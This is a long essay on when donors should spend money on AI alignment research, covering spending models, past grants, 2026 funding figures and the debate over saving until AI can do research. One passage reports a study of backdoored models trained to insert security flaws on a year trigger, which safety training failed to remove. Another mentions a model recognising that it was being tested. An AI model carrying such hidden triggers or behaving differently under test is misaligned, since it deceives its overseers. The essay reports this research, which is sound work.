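The post's figures are inconsistent. For the hard case with a 2050 median, it gives a spending rate of 6.5% in one paragraph, about 5% in another and 9% in a third, so readers can't tell whether a funder who expects a hard problem should spend faster with a median of 2040 or of 2050. For the medium case with a 2040 median, the gain over spending a fixed 4% is 14.9% in a table but "around 30%" in the discussion.

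The best schedule usually raised the chance of success, after discounting, by 5–15% compared with a funder who spends exactly what the investments earn. These increases are proportional. In the test case with $4 billion, the chance was about 32%, so a 15% gain would be about four percentage points.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is further away. This is because a funder facing a harder problem starts on the flat left end of the S-shaped curve, where a little more preparedness hardly improves the odds. A funder with decades to spare can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep middle, but one who expects AGI in 2030 does not have time to wait.

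The amount of money has a similar effect. A funder with ten times as much can reach the steep part immediately and should spend much faster than one with a tenth as much, who should save. In the test case, adding 10% to the $4 billion fund raised the chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, or by roughly 1 in 27,000 for each extra $1 million.

In every case, the funder should divide the money about equally between research and influence, though spending on influence falls faster after 2030 as competition makes influence more expensive. If research and influence can't replace each other at all, the funder should spend quickly to make up for a shortage of influence. But if they can replace each other perfectly, nearly all the money should go to research.

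A higher discount rate also favours spending sooner. Slower investment growth favours spending more slowly, whereas in the two-period example a lower return favoured spending more now. This is probably because slower growth leaves the funder poorer, since a fund growing at 20% a year can spend 15% of its capital and still grow.

Cook and Corlouer also changed the exponent on R to see what happens if research becomes harder or easier as it accumulates. They found faster spending both when research could be split among many people, which they expected, and when progress depended on a few problems that few people could solve, which they could not explain. The second result only weakly supports Ord's argument about serial depth, because the equations do not require one step of research to finish before the next begins.

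Cook and Corlouer's most cautious result comes from a simulation they added a month later, which drew nearly all the inputs at random from a range of plausible values. If the funder had to keep one spending rate forever, 4–6% a year was best. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. The simulation used few random draws, so these figures are rough, but for a funder who doesn't know how hard alignment is, they are probably a better guide than any single cell of the table.

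### Spending after the likeliest date

In a second model, Cook and Corlouer divided the funder's resources differently. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and money, and can use it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, such as adding safety features to current systems. They call using up the stock this way "crunching". If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first crunch no more than about 3% of the stock a year. If the median is 2030, the funder should at first crunch 5–10% a year.

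In every case, crunching peaked after the single most likely date for AGI. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it discredited the model. According to the post, this happens because the stock grows faster than the chance of AGI falls after its peak. If the stock grows by 20% a year and the chance that AGI arrives in a given year falls by only 5% a year, a funder can gain by waiting even after the year in which AGI was most likely.

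The result is also less strange because the most likely date comes before the median in a log-normal distribution. For the timeline with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, that date is about 2027. Crunching could therefore be greatest after the most likely date but years before the median.

The shape of this distribution is a bigger problem than its late peak, because it starts at zero and gives little probability to the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that putting more weight on those years would raise the initial spending rate. As of late 2026, some well-informed forecasters expect AI research to be automated within two or three years, so a funder who shares their view needs a different distribution.

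### One funder and forty guesses

Trammell thought the approach largely sound for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget, but he found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the warning depended on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $400 million a year on research. If money is counted in millions, this buys 6.0 units of research per year before the warning, when the exponent is 0.3, and 1.3 per year after it, when the exponent is 0.05. If money is counted in billions, it buys 0.76 units per year before the warning and 0.96 after it.

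Cook replied that this did not affect the main results, which do not include a warning period. It does cast doubt on the finding that a warning period would raise the chance of success by 36% or 56%, depending on its length. Cook later wrote that he had not recomputed the results with a corrected method.

The choice of units may also have distorted the test of diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend faster if returns diminish more slowly, the opposite of what happens in the two-period example when early AGI is unlikely. But raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.45 also quadruples the research that $100 million buys in a year, which may partly explain the faster spending.

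The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One of the weakest is the rate at which research goes out of date. He guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050, and from this calculated a yearly loss of 3% to 12%. However, he counted 38 years between the two dates instead of 28, and correcting this gives a yearly loss of 4% to 16%.

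The model's 3% annual loss is therefore lower than his most optimistic guess for research on language models, although more general research may stay useful for longer. At that rate, 43% of research is still useful after 28 years. Ord's 2014 guess about specific research allowed for a much larger loss. If research loses its usefulness faster, the case for funding it now is weaker, especially for a funder who thinks AGI is far away.

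Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for. The funder's schedule hardly matters if universities and companies solve the problem themselves, and the model needs no change if they do nothing. The difficult case is when they do some of the research, as AI developers such as Anthropic now do. If others will do a lot of this work in later years, Cotton-Barratt's argument favours giving earlier.

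The model also assumes that returns diminish in the same way every year. In 2022, funders had too few staff to assess proposals and too few good projects to support. Quadrupling their spending at once could have wasted much of it, whereas a few years of training assessors and starting organisations would have let them spend more effectively later. One commenter suspected that such a rapid increase would do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money, and wondered whether funders had run out of projects worth supporting. In the model, more money always buys at least a little more research, which rules out both possibilities.

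The published rates are for all donors combined, so a donor with $1 million shouldn't apply them to their own fund. If the best combined rate is 12% a year and the others are spending 3%, the small donor should give everything now, because the total will still be far below 12%. If the others are spending 20%, the small donor should save everything. This reasoning fails if large funders respond to small ones. A foundation might see that others have paid for a project and keep its own money invested, so total spending wouldn't change. Trammell therefore treated the timing of spending as a game between funders, which is more realistic for a small donor but much harder to solve.

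### From 2022 to 2026

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. He compared two timelines, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the later timeline and then became convinced of the earlier one could raise U by 35–40% by changing the schedule. Changing it after the opposite correction would raise U by about 20%. If the funder's confidence in either timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, adjusting the schedule added little or nothing. By this estimate, a funder has little to gain from revising the budget after every forecast update, but a change of a decade or more in the median is worth acting on.

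The forecasts have changed by about that much since Dickens chose inputs in 2021 and Cook and Corlouer in 2022. The capital has changed too. Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion on the $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. In their model, the best spending rate is lower when there is less money and higher when AGI arrives earlier, so finding the combined effect would require running the model again. The amount available now is also unclear, because nobody knows how much of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion will go to alignment.

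A donor can still make a rough adjustment for the date, because the schedule depends on the number of years left. The medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 were about 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022, so for someone deciding at the end of 2026 they become roughly 2034, 2044 and 2054. Ord's median of 2038 is between the first two, so the medium-difficulty rate for all donors together would be between 12% and 30% a year. The AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 is close to the 12% case. The LEAP experts give a 50% chance by the late 2050s, slightly later than the 10% case. Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of AI research, the end of 2028, is earlier than any case in the table.

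## What past donations to alignment research produced

The models in the last section are based on the assumptions that money buys research and that most of that research stays useful for a decade or more. Three lines of alignment work began before large language models and are old enough to test those assumptions: MIRI's mathematical research, training from human preferences, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network).

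### MIRI's mathematics

In 2015 MIRI's annual budget was about $1 million, according to GiveWell. Nobody knew how an AGI would be built, so MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoning machine should behave. Their best-known result, from 2016, is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before checking them, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. The algorithm treats each probability as a price in a market, and sets the prices so that no efficient trader could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. It needs far too much computing power to be practical.

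Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, partly because an outside expert thought highly of MIRI's work on logical induction. The next year MIRI decided to keep most new results private, so donors could no longer judge most of its new work by reading it. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7.7 million, its largest grant to MIRI. That December, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

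Developers of language models have found little use for MIRI's theorems, but some of its ideas have lasted. For example, AI companies now use its term "corrigibility" to mean an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Very few other people were working on these problems, so most of the research probably wouldn't have happened without MIRI's donors.

### Learning from human preferences

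In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published a way to train a system when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores it gives the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

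P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The system then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as its reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

The method could be applied directly to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, and in 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* called the method very common.

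Donors can claim only part of the credit for the paper. Donors to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, paid some of the researchers, and Google paid the others. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came only three months before the paper, so it can't have paid for much of the work. Other researchers had been training systems from human ratings since at least 2008, so somebody would probably have developed a similar method within a few years anyway.

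The method also made chatbots much easier to sell. Critics argue that it sped up the race to AGI by helping ChatGPT succeed. Christiano replied in 2023 that it probably had little effect on the pace of progress, and that safety researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study its failures.

One such failure is deception. Vox describes an Anthropic team's plan to build a deceptive model and test whether this kind of training would remove the deception. In results published in January 2024, the team reported training some models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. So the 2017 method, though useful for today's assistants, doesn't solve the problem that worried its inventors.

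### Looking inside neural networks

Chris Olah and his colleagues did some of the best-known early interpretability work at Google and then at OpenAI. They studied networks that recognise images and traced how simple parts combine into complex ones. For example, one part of a network responded to cars because it received signals from parts that detected windows, car bodies and wheels.

The approach behind the car detector diagram carried over to language models, though the diagram itself is of little help there. Language models store many ideas in overlapping patterns, which makes single units hard to interpret. In autumn 2023 two groups reported that many of these patterns could be separated with a "sparse autoencoder", a second network that learns to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. One group worked at Anthropic. The other, which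 published a few weeks earlier, was a small team that included people from MATS, a charitably funded training programme.

Companies paid for most of the early work, and donors mainly helped to train the people who joined later. Two groups arrived at sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other, so the method would almost certainly have appeared without either of them. Its usefulness remains unclear. In 2025 a DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. But the same year Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the model recognising a test, and the model then behaved somewhat worse. Anthropic could not have learned this by reading the model's answers.

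### Was the early money wasted?

Donors were most clearly responsible for MIRI's mathematics, which has had the least practical use. They had much less to do with the preference method, which became standard. This supports Ord's warning that people are bad at choosing specific research when a technology is far off. But some people chose well, including Amodei, who recommended research on learning values to GiveWell and two years later helped invent the preference method.

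Three cases are too few to show how often early grants succeed. The preference method and interpretability are easy to remember because they became important, while few people write about grants that produced a forgotten paper. There is no control group, so any claim about what would have happened without the donations is a guess. Companies employed many of the researchers, so two of the cases are better evidence about early research than about early donations.

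A fairer test would start from a complete list of grants. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risks, $10 million to distribute to researchers. The institute's first round funded 37 projects with about $7 million, most of it from Musk. Reviewers could check which of the 37 produced methods or data that the field still uses, or trained people who still work in it. Even a low success rate might be acceptable. If only one project had mattered, the cost of that success would be the whole $7 million, which is less than 1% of what the largest funder expects to commit in 2026.

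### From half a billion dollars to almost two billion

That funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

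Some of this money will pay for several years of work, and much of it is not for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of the foundation's 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight, or 7% of the $168 million. (Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient.) In 2026 Coefficient approved a single grant of $160 million, about 13 times the 2024 alignment figure, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

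The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, estimates what other funders give to AI safety. The table combines its main estimates with Coefficient's own figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
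| Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for by Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | $0 | $20m |
| Total | about $490m | about $1,770m |

The 2026 total is a rough estimate. The bulletin got Longview's figure by doubling the increase shown on its website for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess. Some money is also counted twice because these funders give to one another.

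Governments contribute much less. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a new total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The recipients include LawZero, economists at Yale and MIT studying what AI systems should be designed to remember or forget, and Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable.

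When ministers announced these grants on 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who waited for the summer round would have missed the only one held so far.

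### Whether money is the limit

The equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, according to a rough count of organisations' staff. Another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions, up from 100. The number of technical staff took three years to double, while the funding in the table more than triples in one. Unless hiring speeds up greatly, the extra money will have to pay for higher salaries and more computing power, or go unspent.

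Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for both salaries and computing. Higher pay does little good if charities are only competing for the same people, but it can also attract staff from AI companies, where many of the most experienced researchers work. Coefficient has started Project Tailwind to find potential founders of new organisations, and thinks many of them work at those companies. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after Coefficient first discussed the institute with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

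Some good proposals still go unfunded. Coefficient says it will keep turning down many, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It calls staff time the main limit on its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The post is also a recruitment notice, so Coefficient has a reason to stress the shortage of people. But it tripled its commitments in a year, so it is probably not short of money.

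AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. AISI had judged the other 41 worth developing, but didn't say whether it rejected them for lack of money or for their quality. Funding all 41 at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million. That is small compared with Coefficient's budget, so if the proposals were good and remained unfunded, it was more likely because other funders lacked the time or information to assess them than because they lacked money.

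Small donors can help with that obstacle. Coefficient's public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, according to the bulletin, while Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers can decide within days, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, is reorganising and may pay late. A donor with $50,000 who knows a capable researcher in need of six months' salary may therefore do more good by funding that researcher than by adding to a large organisation's budget.

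### The money that disappeared in 2022

Donors have overestimated future funding before. In 2021 Benjamin Todd estimated that people in the effective altruism movement had committed about $46 billion to its causes. After Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, roughly a third of that was left.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, within a year. It had committed about $160 million when its staff resigned in November, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people, and others later had to return money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how much funding was still available.

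Donors who held back because they expected FTX to pay for the work made a mistake. But donors who still had cash when FTX collapsed in November 2022 could rescue half-finished projects with trained staff, so keeping some money in reserve was valuable. The field still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total and gets most of its money from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. That dependence is weakening, since Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes that year.

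### New fortunes from AI companies

Future donations could be much larger than past ones. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports.

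Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary. The value of the promised donations also changes every day. By the following Tuesday the shares had fallen below the offering price and the company was worth just over $1 trillion, which would reduce the fund's 5% to little more than $50 billion.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of their money can reach a charity before then. Not all of it will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups also hope for a share. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double the field's expected 2026 funding. The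 historian Benjamin Soskis expects these donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but points out that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025, as WTOP News reports, but set no deadline. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). The amount paid is at most a few per cent of the $25 billion.

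Only some of these grants concern alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and newsrooms. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation calls technical alignment central to its work but "only one part of the puzzle". In mid-2026 the *ai safety funder bulletin* listed no general applications or open call for proposals at the foundation. A research group that needs to pay salaries in January 2027 would be unwise to count on a grant from the foundation or from Anthropic's shareholders when hiring.

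## Whether to save money until AI can do the research

Alignment research seems to lack people more than money, and new AI fortunes may widen the gap, so a large donor might do better to wait until AI systems can do the research. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, made this argument to his colleague Tom Davidson in a podcast on 30 July 2026. They were talking informally about unfinished research, but the episode drew strong objections within two weeks.

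### MacAskill's case

According to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow by a factor of 10 to 100, because share prices don't yet reflect what AI will do. Over ten years, a tenfold return is about 26% a year and a hundredfold return about 58%. To grow tenfold by the end of 2029, the money would have to more than double every year.

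MacAskill also denies that AGI is a deadline for spending, and thinks donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. Jackson Wagner described a similar window in a reply to ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025). He wrote that work on AI is neglected today, but it is hard to tell what matters. Long after superintelligence arrives, people may be dead or money may be meaningless. During the transition between these periods, people can still change the outcome and can see more clearly what needs doing, though many others will also be trying to help.

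The main reason for a large donor to wait for that period is that more labour would be available. Suppose a foundation wanted to spend $1 billion on technical alignment research today. At $300,000 a year each, that would pay all of the roughly 600 people in the field for five and a half years, but they already have jobs, and training more takes time. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, the foundation could run as many as it could afford. If its money had also grown tenfold, and an AI researcher cost a tenth as much as a person, each dollar saved would buy a hundred times as much research as it would today.

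MacAskill and Davidson would have these researchers work on interpretability, computer security, pandemic defence, and neglected subjects that need only thought, such as population ethics. They also expect prices to shift so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while.

He still thinks donors should take the good opportunities that exist now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year, and that the best of these will often be ones that help donors give more, and faster, later on. But in an unpublished draft, he estimated that a large donor might want to give away only about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. That figure comes from *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply written for the grantmaking platform Manifund, which had seen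 the draft. Manifund's own figure is 30–50%.

### Everyone else's money grows too

Manifund's main objection is that the people most likely to fund AI safety in future already own shares in AI companies. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving, a tenfold return does not increase that impact when everyone else's money has also grown tenfold. Manifund imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor will supply only 1% of the total.

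The $100 billion figure looks far too high for AI safety. Rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, whereas Nan Ransohoff's estimates of giving from new AI fortunes assume something like 10%. At 1.5%, giving $100 billion a year would require $6.7 trillion of wealth, and most of the donations would go to other causes.

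If new donors instead double the field's $1.8 billion a year, and that sum then grows tenfold, the field would have about $35 billion a year. Counting the donor's own money in each total, $1 billion given now would be 36% of this year's funding, and the same money, grown to $10 billion, would be 22% of the later year's. Waiting still does worse, but by a factor of less than two, compared with fifty in Manifund's example.

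Manifund's second argument is that new organisations and donors need time to learn. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it and earn people's trust. Donors need practice, and the more they give now, the sooner they can see which grants worked. MacAskill has a similar worry, and told Davidson that his whole argument might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that more AI labour can't speed up. This is Ord's serial depth applied to grantmaking. If a grant takes a year to show results, a foundation that starts two years before the end can learn from only two rounds of grants, however many AI assistants it has.

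Manifund also thinks MacAskill underestimates how much donors could usefully spend now. It points out that American campaigns will spend $20 billion on the 2026 election, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be very valuable. That may be right, but election spending doesn't fund alignment research, and opponents can counter it with their own spending. Manifund also has an interest in donors giving now, since it distributes donations and suggested, half in jest, that someone give $100 million to its own programme.

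### How much extinction matters to the answer

Part of the dispute is about what the money is for. In a later comment, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees can wait, because how to steer may become clearer during the intelligence explosion. A donor to alignment research mostly wants to prevent an AI takeover, and the work has to be ready before AI systems are capable of one. So a donor could accept MacAskill's reasoning in general but reject it for alignment research.

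In *AI #181*, an August 2026 edition of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time the money has grown, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. He concluded that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible, though he accepted some hedging between possible futures. His argument leaves out Wagner's transition period, in which nobody yet knows the outcome. MacAskill's position depends on that period lasting long enough for a foundation to spend most of its money well, and it may last only months if takeoff is fast.

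Manifund has a related concern about MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could let an aligned AI run a foundation. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded to Manifund like letting them take over. Manifund would rather spend the money while people still have power, and use today's AI for tasks it can already do.

### A tenfold return in the two-period formula

In the two-period formula for dividing a fund between the start and the end of a decade, the best split depends heavily on the return. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and making any saved money useless. If savings earn 5% a year after inflation, the donor should give everything now. If they would grow tenfold, the best share to give now is 11%, and if they would grow a hundredfold, it is about 1%.

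Nobody knows which return to expect, so a donor may choose the wrong share. The table shows how much of the best achievable benefit they would lose with each choice, again assuming a 50% chance of AGI.

| Share given now | Loss if savings grow tenfold | Loss if savings grow 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 11% | 0% | 21% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 8% | 7% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |

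A donor who gives half now loses at most about 8% of the benefit, whether or not the high return appears. One who gives 5% now loses almost nothing if it appears and a quarter of the benefit if it doesn't. The two sides' figures are only loosely comparable with the table, because they cover the three years to the end of 2029 and the table covers a decade. Still, the comparison favours Manifund's range for a donor who is unsure about the return.

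MacAskill could answer that 50% is too high. If money stays useful after AGI arrives, p in the formula should be the chance that the donor never gets to use the savings, which might be much lower than the chance of AGI. If p is 20% and the return is tenfold, the best share to give now falls below 1%.

The formula also treats the return and the date of AGI as unrelated. If shares in AI companies grew tenfold, the most likely reason would be that AI was improving quickly, and AGI would then probably be near. If AGI is decades away, the same shares may do no better than the rest of the market. The largest returns would therefore tend to arrive when the donor has the least time to spend them, so the tenfold column makes saving look better than it is.

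The formula also leaves out the possibility that early giving grows in value. In the formula, a dollar of research paid for now is still worth a dollar at the end of the decade. If a dollar spent now on founding organisations and training people produced as much research by then as five dollars would buy, the best share to give now would rise from 11% to 33%. If it produced as much as eight dollars would buy, the best share would be 100%.

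The calculation also leaves out other donors' money. With the same 50% chance and tenfold return, a small donor whose gift hardly changes the total should be compared against the growth of the whole field's spending. If the benefit is the square root of total spending, giving now is better only if the total at the end of the decade will be more than 81 times what it is at the start. If the benefit is total spending to the 0.3 power, the threshold is 23 times. If every doubling of the total does the same amount of good, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, it is 9 times. If total spending grows twentyfold, giving now is better under the last assumption and waiting is better under the other two. MacAskill and Manifund could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about waiting if they assumed different rates of diminishing returns, which nobody has measured.

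### Do investors expect AGI?

MacAskill's high returns depend on other investors being wrong about AI. An older post, *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* (2019), faced the same difficulty. It argued that in a slow takeoff, publicly traded companies would lead AI research and their shareholders would receive much of the gain. It concluded that donors should buy a basket of these shares, or even an index fund, and give later.

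Readers raised several objections:

- In Paul Christiano's version of a slow takeoff, one reader pointed out, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A donor might come out of those four years with twice as much money and only a year or two in which to spend it on safety.
- AI shares can be expected to beat the market only if investors have undervalued them. The author first denied claiming this and later said that AI companies were probably somewhat undervalued.
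- If the world is neglecting AI, donations may be an even better bargain than shares. An investor might end up owning more of the world economy but supplying less of the money spent on influencing AI, which is the point Manifund made seven years later.

The author accepted much of the last objection, and agreed that giving now looked very good for a donor with no other use for the money, provided the opportunities were sensible bets. The investment advice did well, but an investor who is right about AI can still miss the company that gains most. The post's list of AI companies included Google, Microsoft, Baidu and IBM but left out Nvidia, whose shares rose far more than tenfold over the next six years.

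A reader of Manifund's reply thought that anyone who could count on such returns should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund answered that people who follow AI had needed no special skill to beat the market in recent years, since Anthropic and Nvidia were obvious choices. That is true of the past, but Anthropic is already worth over $1 trillion, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth about as much as the whole world produces in a year. That could happen only if AI had transformed the economy, so the highest returns depend on the intelligence explosion and are not a separate reason for optimism about saving.

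The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for investors' expectations in interest rates. Their argument, published in 2023, starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, m is their yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is 1%, m is zero, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate is 31%, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more interest. If they expect 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance that AI kills everyone, the rate is 8%, because people who may not live to spend their savings also have less reason to save.

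Good and bad expectations about AI therefore both raise interest rates. Long-term real rates were below 2% at the time, and the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next thirty years. The American rate was about a percentage point higher by 2025, but heavier government borrowing could explain the increase as easily as expectations about AI.

If investors are well informed, low rates are evidence that AGI is far off, and a donor should expect ordinary returns. If investors are wrong, as MacAskill believes, a donor with a better forecast can profit, but only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the gains. In that case, low rates also make borrowing cheap, so a donor who is sure that AGI is near could borrow for thirty years and give the money away today. The equation is a weak guide to behaviour, though, because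 few savers would cash in a pension over a 5% risk of extinction, even if they believed in it.

### Selling shares in AI companies

The choice is most pressing for people who work at AI companies and plan to give away their shares. Many Anthropic employees will be free to sell in spring 2027.

One argument for selling and giving soon is that many future donors hold the same few investments. If they all wait and the shares rise, they will all have money to give at once, and each dollar will buy less. If the shares fall, they will all become poorer together, as happened when FTX collapsed. Opponents of AI regulation own similar shares, so while a donor saves for a political campaign, the other side's budget may grow just as much.

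A donor can also sell shares in an AI developer without giving away all the proceeds at once. Moving the money into several technology companies keeps much of the gain from AI progress without depending on a single firm, and the donor can still give quickly if a good project appears.

The best reason to wait is that donors learn. Suppose $1 given to a donor's favourite project today achieves as much as $1.50 given next year. Then waiting is worthwhile only if the money earns a return above 50%. But the donor may find a better project by next year. If the freedom to switch makes each dollar given then 20% more valuable, the required return falls to 25%. However, donors learn partly by watching this year's grants, so if they all waited, they would know less when choosing next year.

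Keeping AI shares could also serve as a hedge, because they gain the most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work may be needed most. Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI speeds it up. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, so one donor's effect is probably small. The more serious problem is again that the donor might not have time to spend the gains.

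Donors who sell have reason to be careful about where they put the money. Karnofsky once suggested American donor-advised funds to people who wanted to wait. These funds give an immediate tax deduction but can pay only for charitable work, which rules out most lobbying. Asterisk calls them "a scandal" and criticizes wealth advisers for marketing them to newly rich Anthropic employees as a place to park money.

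### Can AI do alignment research?

MacAskill's plan depends on AI systems that can replace human researchers, and the evidence so far is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. This is encouraging because repairing known faults is a large part of everyday alignment work. But there is usually some way to tell whether a repair to a known fault has worked, and Anthropic was reporting on its own systems.

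Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on something closer to a researcher's whole job by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have just answered a question themselves may judge a rival answer harshly. Still, the result fits the models' poor performance on the tasks requiring judgment in METR's November update.

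AI is already helping with more theoretical work. Mowshowitz reports that John Wentworth, who studies the mathematical foundations of agents, found in the summer of 2026 that Claude had finally begun to speed up his research meaningfully. If AI can make existing researchers faster, donors can pay for their computing time now instead of waiting for AI to replace them.

It may also be hard to tell when AI has become good enough. Redwood Research worked with Anthropic on a Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores models on the quality and consistency of their arguments, including arguments about decision theory. Mowshowitz expects the index to stop being accurate once models reason better than people, because it depends on matching human judgment. If he is right, a foundation waiting for AI to become good at philosophy would have no reliable sign that it had.

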